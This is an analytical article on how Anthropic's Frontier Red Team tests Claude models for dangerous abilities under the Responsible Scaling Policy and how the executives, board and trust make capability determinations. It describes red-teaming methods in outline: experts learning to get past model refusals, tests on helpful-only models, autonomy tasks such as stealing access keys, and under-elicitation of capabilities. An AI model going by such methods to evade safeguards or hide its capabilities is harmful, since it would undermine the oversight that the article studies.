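# The Frontier Red Team's role in Anthropic's capability determinations under its Responsible Scaling Policy

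## The team, the policy and the people who decide

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Since September 2023 it has followed its own voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for managing catastrophic risks from those models. The policy ties the protections around a model to what the model can do, so Anthropic has to judge what each new Claude model can do. The Frontier Red Team, a research group inside the company, has supplied much of the evidence by testing Claude for dangerous abilities. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the judgement.

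Anthropic's public wording can blur this division of labour. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote about a threshold for automated AI research on its policy updates page, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold". Readers can't tell from that sentence who ran the tests behind the determination or who approved it.

### How the policy works

Under the RSP, Anthropic describes in advance a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold. It then tests a model, compares the results with the threshold and sets the model's safeguards accordingly.

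AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an archive copy of version 2.0, includes a weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. For example, if a new model gives a biology graduate nothing useful beyond what a search engine would turn up, it is well below the threshold and its existing safeguards can stay. If the model helps the graduate get through the steps where amateurs normally fail, it has reached the threshold and Anthropic has to protect it more strictly.

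Tests can also be inconclusive. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. A capability determination is the formal decision about whether a model has reached a threshold or whether Anthropic can rule that out. Version 2.0 also called for tests on models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, since a thief or a skilled user might get around that training. Ordinary users have no access to such a version of Claude, so they cannot easily repeat the tests.

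Anthropic groups the safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each set includes deployment safeguards against misuse by users and security safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model in October 2024, and its security safeguards were meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is stricter. Its deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security safeguards have to hold against criminal hackers and terrorist organisations, among others. A threshold may require one type of safeguard or both. In the first version of the policy, "ASL" could also describe a model, which is why the phrase "an ASL-2 model" appears in older texts. Since version 2.0, the term has covered only safeguards.

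Outsiders learn about this mostly from system cards, the public documents on testing and safety that Anthropic issues when it releases a model. Anthropic used to call them model cards.

Anthropic wrote the RSP and can change it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a framework of this kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. They also report that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it admitted that the older versions had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause in development. This doesn't show that any particular determination was wrong, but it makes it more important to know who produced the evidence and how free they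 were to report bad news.

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The dates and changes below come from its updates page and the changelog in the latest version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

- 1.0 (19 September 2023): the initial policy.
- 2.0 (15 October 2024): separated thresholds from safeguards and introduced the Capability Report, an internal document that sets out test findings and argues from them.
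- 2.1 (31 March 2025): added a weapons threshold concerning state programmes and split the AI research threshold in two.
- 2.2 (14 May 2025): narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 security must protect.
- 3.0 (24 February 2026): rewrote the whole policy and introduced Risk Reports, periodic assessments across Anthropic's models.
- 3.1 (2 April 2026): clarified the AI research threshold.
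- 3.2 (29 April 2026): gave new powers over external review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body in Anthropic's governance.
- 3.3 (26 May 2026): revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- 3.4 (8 July 2026): revised the AI research threshold again and let Anthropic show fully unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff.

Before version 2.0, the policy relied on evaluations that Anthropic specified in advance. The company dropped that approach in 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. From then on, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests served best. This probably improved the testing, but it also left more to the discretion of the people who designed the tests and read the results.

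### The Frontier Red Team

The team's work slightly predates the policy. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In July 2023, two months before the first RSP, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a pilot project that applied the method to biological threats to national security. Anthropic and outside specialists first worked out what kind of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would need to be. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning the company's model and learning to get past its refusals, using a private interface without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests, with the longer-term aim of turning expert knowledge into automated evaluations that it could rerun on later models.

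The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than they could with the internet alone. The company thought this effect was probably small in 2023 but growing fast enough to become a real danger within two or three years.

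Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, and it gave no scores. It also listed measuring the speed-up over a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. The conclusion about malicious users therefore looks more like informed expert judgement than a measured result, and no outsider could check it from what Anthropic released. There was a decent reason for the secrecy, since a public list of the biological questions that a chatbot answers well could help malicious users, but it meant that from the beginning the public got the team's conclusions without most of the evidence.

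Anthropic said in the same post that it was building up a research team for this work. A later, undated Anthropic statement, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, said a former UK government official was launching and leading the new team, and placed that person outside the company's six main safety and security teams of the time. Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business report from July, identified Graham as the team's leader and described Graham's call for such standards. So the head of the testing team also speaks for the company in public policy debate.

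*Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, drew on a year of work across four model releases. It reported that Claude models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in parts of biology. Anthropic called these early warning signs, but judged that the models did not yet substantially raise risks to national security.

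On the team's research blog, Anthropic lists the team's fields as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, meaning AI that acts with little human direction. By late November 2026, *Frontier Red Team*, the team's page on the company website, listed "national security" instead of biosecurity. Anthropic states there that the team's mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them", and that its audience is decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The page does not mention the RSP, thresholds or the release of new Claude models.

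Most of the work featured there concerns computer security. The four featured posts cover a form of cryptographic proof, the use of Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source software libraries, the origins of a widely used cryptographic standard, and a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities. Yet neither version 2.0 nor version 3.4 of the policy has a separate capability threshold for cybersecurity. In 2024 Anthropic promised only to keep assessing cyber abilities, and Williams and Freund note that the 2026 rewrite removed even that reference. The thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Much of the team's most visible work therefore falls outside the areas where a test result can lead to a formal determination.

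Anthropic lists the Frontier Red Team as one of seven research teams, alongside Alignment, Economics, Engineering, Interpretability, Science and Societal Impacts. It does not state on the team's page who the team reports to, or whether the team became part of the Anthropic Institute in 2026. The reporting line matters because a team that answered to an executive with a launch date to meet would be less able to deliver an unwelcome finding than one that answered to the RSO or the board.

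The Frontier Red Team is not named in version 3.4 of the policy, under which "internal subject matter experts" assess risks and draft the reports. The testing procedure in version 2.0 is even vaguer, using "we" for whoever will design the tests and compile the findings. The team's role in determinations is therefore known from system cards and Anthropic's other statements. Anthropic could give the testing to a different group without amending version 3.4 or breaking any promise in it.

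### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive

The policy does set out the roles of the decision-makers. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a designated member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. Under version 3.4, the RSO approves decisions on developing and deploying models in light of the risk assessments, and checks major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also ensures that the work has enough resources, receives reports of possible violations, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it when its meaning is unclear.

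Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was Responsible Scaling Officer in the policy's first year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy describes the role but doesn't name the person who holds it.

The RSO shares these decisions with the chief executive. Under version 2.0, the two received the findings on a model, made "the ultimate determination" on whether Anthropic had shown it to be far enough below a threshold, and settled questions about its deployment. Under version 3.4, they decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. Version 3.4 has no rule for a disagreement between them.

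Authority is concentrated in a few people. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models and hears complaints about how they were applied. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and send reports to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, the possible recipients must include a board member. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right two people received the evidence and signed the decision, but would have no mandate to judge whether they interpreted the evidence correctly.

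### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) sit above the two executives. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says that the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. Their main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

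In capability determinations, the board and the trust mostly receive information. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy, and the report behind it, with both bodies before going ahead, but did not need their agreement. Version 3.4 requires their explicit approval only when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

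The board also overlaps with the management it oversees. Dario Amodei sits on it, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Once the share sale is complete, a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. The chief executive and both RSOs named above are among those co-founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

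It is also unclear how well the trustees can question a technical finding. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership is still changing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported a scientist's appointment in October 2026. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect in April 2026, trustees have been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewer.

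## How the team's report became a formal step, from Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Both times it decided that ASL-2 safeguards were enough. But by the second decision, Anthropic required a written report on what the model could do, and it publicly identified the Frontier Red Team as the author.

### Claude 3 under the first policy

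In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic drew on red teaming when it estimated that Claude 2, its leading model in September 2023, belonged at ASL-2. It promised to test later models after every fourfold jump in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A fourfold jump means a model performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training.

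Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as succeeding at half of a set of tasks. A model also counted if further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training budget would bring it to either threshold.

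Anthropic first ran this process in full on Claude 3. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, the testers worked over several rounds, mainly with a version of the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, that refused fewer requests than the public version.

The autonomy test had five tasks, such as stealing access keys from a service like Anthropic's own, or writing a program that uses a language model to spread between unprotected computers. A model reached the warning line if it passed at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Opus failed at least three of the five. It did pass a simplified version of one task, which was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service.

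Five tasks is a small sample, as a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on version 2.0. A model that could do exactly half of all tasks of this kind would have an even chance of failing three or more out of five picked at random. The details of Opus's failures are more reassuring than the count, because even after the testers made some of the tasks easier, the model gave up early, made simple mistakes and couldn't debug its own errors.

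In biology, Anthropic compared people below expert level who used Claude with people who had only Google. The warning line was an accuracy gain of more than 25 per cent on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons. A gain of 25 per cent over Claude 2.1 on either of two automated question sets would also have crossed it. Anthropic found a "minor uplift" in accuracy and some time saved with the unprotected model, but gave no figures. On some experimental tests of biological design, Opus did worse than Claude 2.1. Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. Under-elicitation can seriously undermine a finding that a model is safe enough, because a patient attacker may get better results than the testers did.

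To cross the cybersecurity threshold, Opus had to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six classes of expert task, and security specialists then had to agree that the transcripts showed a researcher's intuition. Opus scored 30 per cent on one task, but the specialists were not worried, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed an attacker who had already done most of the work.

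Anthropic classified all the Claude 3 models as ASL-2, but conceded that its results did not comprehensively rule out risk. Its account of the tests mentions outside experts who agreed with the biological and cyber findings, but otherwise uses only "we", so readers could not learn which team ran the tests or who made the decision.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed some of that two months later. It lists the Frontier Red Team as one of two teams working on threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm with a model and how, and as one of four building the evaluations. It also describes the Alignment Stress-Testing team, a separate group meant to take a more adversarial view of the company's safety work. That team had already commented on possible under-elicitation in the Claude 3 Opus tests. Anthropic shared the comments with its board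 and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. Claude 3 therefore had an internal critique too, although the model card's account of the tests didn't mention it.

Anthropic released a fuller evaluations report on Opus at the same time, and it is much less reassuring than the model card. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a passage from the report in which the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". Anthropic's teams informally estimated that, with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, Opus had roughly a 30 per cent chance of crossing the warning line for autonomy, 30 per cent for weapons and 5 per cent for cyber. Anthropic had deliberately set those lines below the real danger level, so crossing one would have meant that the company's existing tests could no longer rule the danger out, not that Opus was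 dangerous.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* explains that the model had not made the fourfold jump that would have required full testing, though it solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 per cent for Opus. Anthropic tested it anyway, found that it stayed below every preset threshold and classified it as ASL-2. The company did not publish the thresholds or the scores for the dangerous-capability tests.

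The addendum credits the work to "our safety teams" and gives the first indication of who would have decided a hard case. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to convene a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the evaluation leads and outside specialists. The British government's AI Safety Institute also tested a nearly final version before release, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did an initial assessment of the model's autonomy.

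### Four shortfalls in the first year

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it also published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It listed four shortfalls and judged that none had posed more than minimal risk. That judgment is probably right for the models of 2024, but lapses like these could make a finding of "not reached" less reliable than it appears.

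The smallest was that Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, having used the extra days to improve its elicitation. The limit matters because a test result becomes outdated as people find better ways to prompt and adapt a model, but three days make little difference. Anthropic's remedy matters more. It doubled the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

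Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks in version 1.0 without changing the policy. If testers can change the test after the company has set the pass mark, they can end up, even unintentionally, with one the model happens to fail. Anthropic described the original tasks as placeholders and thought the new ones better captured work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It blamed the lapse on an ambiguity in the policy's text. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first accused the company of misdescribing the autonomy threshold, but withdrew the charge after an exchange with staff and other readers about what version 1.0 meant.

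The missing elicitation techniques were a more serious problem. Some tests had left out chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in steps before answering, and best-of-N sampling, where the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. Both were basic methods in 2024, and any competent attacker would have tried them. Anthropic replied that its internal report had disclosed the gaps and that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The commentary disputed this. A member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team then restated Anthropic's argument in the comments, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring it up to them. This claim is more defensible than Anthropic's original wording, but it holds only while models remain far from the thresholds.

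The fourth shortfall concerned the safety buffer. Version 1.0 called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model that passed its tests would not become dangerous before the next round. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish that margin. It admitted that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Without the buffer, a test can show that a model is below the threshold when tested, but gives little evidence that it will stay there in the months before the next test.

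Outsiders learned of all four because Anthropic chose to tell them. The company also decided how much each one mattered.

### The procedure in version 2.0

Version 2.0 turned the testing into a sequence with a document at its centre. Anthropic set out these steps:

1. **Preliminary assessment.** Anthropic checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. It is if effective compute has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements after training have piled up. The RSO can also order full testing at any time. Otherwise the process stops here.
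2. **Comprehensive assessment.** The testers map the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, run tests that give strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills, and show that realistic attackers could not get much more out of it. They also make an informal forecast of how far results will improve before the next round. All this should ideally take about a month.
3. **Capability Report.** Anthropic writes up the findings, argues that the threshold is far enough away and recommends what to do about deployment.
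4. **Feedback.** Internal teams and outside experts comment on the report.
5. **Decision.** The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the argument succeeds and settle any questions about deployment.
6. **Notice to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.** If the two executives want to deploy the model, they first send both bodies their decision, the report and the feedback.

If the argument fails, the move to ASL-3 comes with a further assessment, to check that the model does not need ASL-4.

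The Capability Report has to record the evidence and also make "an affirmative case" that the model is still below the threshold. Because it has to argue for one conclusion, feedback on it is especially important. Under version 2.0, the general purpose of that feedback is to improve future methods. The two executives would "likely" seek comments before they decide, but only for "high-stakes issues." Anthropic could therefore have followed version 2.0 fully and still collected the criticism after the decision.

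Anthropic also promised to give ordinary staff a summary of each report and to show a smaller group a version with few redactions, so that someone might spot a technical problem. Even so, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concluded that the decision procedure amounted to little more than the chief executive and the RSO deciding, and called for strong auditing by third parties. The criticism is a fair reading of the text, but the best evidence of how the procedure worked in practice is the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

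### The chain of reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* finally names the teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the model and summarises its findings in a report. The Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the report and writes a critique. Both documents then go to the RSO and the chief executive, who make the determination. Anthropic calls this its standard process, so the critique had become a normal part of the decision, which is more than version 2.0 strictly required.

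The testing also changed. Anthropic describes its approach to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as new, although the tests on Claude 3 Opus had already included versions from earlier in its training. The testers examined six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from throughout its training: an early one with little fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, two release candidates and the final model. The early snapshots let the team adapt its tests to extended thinking, a new feature in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

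Some snapshots did better on weapons and others on cyber or autonomy, so testing only the final model could have missed a capability that the same training run had produced. The Capability Report therefore gave the highest score that any snapshot had reached on each test. The public system card mostly gives the final model's scores, so the decision-makers may have seen higher numbers than everyone else. The team did not repeat its trials with human participants on the final model, but it did check that the model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier snapshots.

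The first round of results was hard to interpret. Anthropic describes "complex patterns" in what the model could do, and it added several rounds in which the two teams challenged each other's assumptions and revised their analyses. It also consulted outside experts on the final results. The Frontier Red Team then issued a final report, the stress-testers commented on that version too, and the two executives decided on ASL-2.

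The published results show why they might have needed the extra rounds.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a bioweapon, with Claude's help | Average score of 80% indicates ASL-3 ability | 50% and 57% in two groups |
| Multi-step virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 69.7% |
| Virology questions with images | Consistent expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
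| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Software faults that take over an hour to fix | More than 50% of 42 problems | 23% |
| Removing near-duplicates from a data file | 20% of attempts succeed | 4 of 30 attempts (13%) |

The planning trial was the most important test. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24 per cent with the internet alone and 50 per cent with an unprotected version of Claude. Anthropic employees averaged 27 and 57 per cent. Claude thus raised scores by a factor of about 2.1. Anthropic had worked out that a factor of 5 or more in a realistic trial would mean significant extra risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The factor of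 2.1 is imprecise, because scores in the assisted groups had margins of about 20 points either way. One employee scored 91 per cent, but every plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure.

Other results were less clear evidence of safety. The virology score fell in a middle range that could not rule the threshold in or out. Claude beat the human baseline on the image questions, as its predecessor had, but Anthropic did not state whether this met its own cutoff. Anthropic also stopped using a public set of laboratory questions to rule out danger, because the models had become too good at answering them. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt, though it was sometimes more accurate than before.

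No single test showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold. The finding rested on a judgement that the model's failures in complete plans mattered more than its strong scores on separate pieces of knowledge. It therefore depended on the write-up as much as on the tests, and the write-up is where the Frontier Red Team had the most room to shape the outcome. The judgement seems reasonable, because a plan with one critical mistake doesn't produce a weapon, but it would be easier to assess if the system card included the report and the critique.

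The American and British government AI institutes tested the model before release, and Anthropic used their analysis in its determination. Anthropic also gave both institutes and METR a copy of the Capability Report for comment, but did not include their comments in the system card.

### Two teams in one company

Anthropic describes the stress-testers' review as independent. The stress-testers are independent of the Frontier Red Team, but both teams and the two people who read their reports work for Anthropic, which wants to release the model. None of them could routinely publish a dissent if the decision went against them.

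The teams were not fully separate from the work under review either. In May 2024 Anthropic listed the Alignment Stress-Testing team among the four teams building evaluations, and also presented it as a check on them. The team member who answered criticism under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* mentioned helping to update and implement the policy. People who help design a test, or the rules for using it, are not well placed to notice that the whole approach is wrong. The repeated exchanges over Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have exposed weak reasoning, or they may just have led the two teams to a shared view. The public record gives no example of a conclusion that changed.

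Still, the separation helps. A tester who has spent months on a set of experiments can easily overrate them, and a colleague assigned to find flaws is an easy and effective remedy. The critics also have access that an outside reviewer would struggle to get, including to unprotected models and sensitive biological results. And since their comments go to the executives alongside the report, the Frontier Red Team can't quietly leave them out. The arrangement deals fairly well with honest errors in the testing, but does much less about pressure that affects everyone in the company at once, such as a launch date or a rival's release. Anthropic would have needed a reviewer whose job did not depend on the company to address that pressure.

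The process led Anthropic to warn in the system card that it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and to announce that it was speeding up work on systems to detect misuse. A warning about the next model is easier to give than a finding that delays the current one, but it publicly committed the company to expensive preparations. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, after keeping every earlier model at ASL-2, as Fortune (2025) reported.

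## Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards without a firm finding

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models says the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for that model.

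| Question | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does Opus 4 need ASL-3? | Not ruled out, evaluation continuing | ASL-3 as a provisional precaution |
| Does Opus 4 need ASL-4? | Ruled out | Nothing beyond ASL-3 |
| Does Sonnet 4 need ASL-3? | Ruled out | Stays at ASL-2 |

Anthropic uses two kinds of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that it lacks the ability. Passing a rule-in test, which has a higher bar, is positive evidence that the model has the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-outs, and rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Opus 4 fell roughly between the two, doing too well for Anthropic to rule the danger out but not well enough to rule it in.

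### Who produced the evidence

For Claude Opus 4, reports went from the Frontier Red Team through the Alignment Stress-Testing team to the RSO and the chief executive, as they had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the Capability Report. Anthropic writes that the two executives, the board and the trust oversaw the process, but it doesn't describe any vote or approval by the board or the trust.

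Outside partners did much of the biological evaluation. Deloitte's specialists graded the main trial, questioned the models for three days and wrote a set of 33 knowledge questions. SecureBio and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks. The American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic promised them a lightly redacted copy of the Capability Report.

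Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the two institutes' analysis. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level results. The company's own evidence therefore covered only biological weapons, one of the four classes of weapon in the threshold.

In the detailed results, Anthropic mostly stops naming its teams. It writes that "we" ran the trial and "we" were unable to rule out ASL-3. The Frontier Red Team presumably ran the trial, judging by Anthropic's account of the process. It is less clear whether the second statement describes the team's recommendation or the executives' decision. Anthropic credits its Safeguards team with a separate set of tests, but those measured whether the models refuse harmful requests, not what they could do with the refusals removed.

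### The uplift trial

The bioweapons acquisition trial repeated the two-day planning exercise from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests, with groups of 8 to 10 people. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its extended thinking and research tools, but no advice on how to use them. Anthropic hired outside participants through the firms SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte again graded the plans.

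| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic kept its earlier thresholds, a factor of 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant extra risk, and also counted a raw gain of 0.8 as significant. Opus 4's factor of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, and every participant still made at least one critical error, but Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

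That was a sensible reading of a small trial. The true factor could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to above 6, depending on where each group's true average fell within its margin of error. The grading was also unstable. Anthropic had reported a factor of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but it fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric, a change about twice as large as the gap between Opus 4 and the 2.8 line.

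The trial also had little chance of producing a firm finding of danger. Because the internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a factor of only 4 and a raw gain of 0.75, too low to reach either of the upper lines. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave it in doubt. Anthropic also considered a written exercise a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, which depends on hands-on skill, materials and persistence as well.

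Other results made Opus 4 look more worrying. It scored 83 per cent on one of the two long virology tasks, above the 80 per cent threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, and 72 per cent on the other, in the middle range. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and several outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But it beat experts on only 17 of the 33 knowledge questions, no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it repeatedly made errors that would have stopped many real attempts.

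The evidence that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards is weaker than the table of conclusions suggests. The model scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the virology tasks, where a score below 50 per cent was needed to rule ASL-3 out. Anthropic instead cited the 80 per cent threshold, which the model had not reached. The trial also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released model. The better argument for ASL-2 is that Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly behind Opus 4, but this argument depends on the earlier judgement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet being correct.

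To rule out ASL-4, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was far from giving substantial help to a state weapons programme. One outside expert spent two days with the model and thought it was unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree. Opus 4 scored below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tests. It averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but those questions had no clear pass mark or human baseline, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence. All of this supports ruling out ASL-4, but Anthropic called its work on what a state programme would need from a model "preliminary", so its confidence seems a little high.

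### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the rule that the company must treat a model as over a threshold unless it can show otherwise. A footnote covers cases like this one, in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic is still not satisfied that it can rule out the risk.

If testers can't tell whether a model improves people's plans by a factor of 2 or 4, the model moves to ASL-3 under a rule-out standard. If Anthropic had to prove danger before acting, the model would stay at ASL-2 while testing continued. The rule-out standard makes bad news easier for the Frontier Red Team to deliver, because the team only has to report that it can't make a good case that the model is safe, rather than convince two executives that it is dangerous.

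Anthropic presented the move to ASL-3 as voluntary caution, noting that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But in the same announcement, it acknowledged that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model not yet found to be far enough below a threshold. The testers could not support that finding for Opus 4, so the policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards.

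*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next top model would get stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. The company wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were required and to start improving them early. The test results for Opus 4 therefore can't be the whole explanation for ASL-3. The Frontier Red Team's work on the previous model may have contributed more to the decision, and the Opus 4 results then kept Anthropic from reversing it.

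The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material related to biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, searched past conversations for misuse and gave vetted users exemptions for legitimate science. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, which included requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

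Version 2.2 also covered models that needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready. The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network, and had to share the plan with the board and the trust. If interim measures were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. The policy set no deadline for determining whether a model needed ASL-3 once those safeguards were in place. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2, but it had much less reason to settle this with the safeguards already running.

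### The dispute over commitments

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Its one substantive change made ASL-3 security easier to meet by reducing the range of attackers that the safeguards had to stop. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

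Critics accused Anthropic of lowering the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it. The definition depends on access rather than skill, and Anthropic did not say how many employees it covers. If it covers many, the change could also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminal hackers often get in through an employee's account.

Anthropic said the weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair argument about amateurs with biology degrees, but it is weaker if a thief sells or publishes the model. Anthropic also posted a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so it did not hide the change. The timing still looks bad, though public information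 does not establish whether Anthropic was failing the older standard before 14 May.

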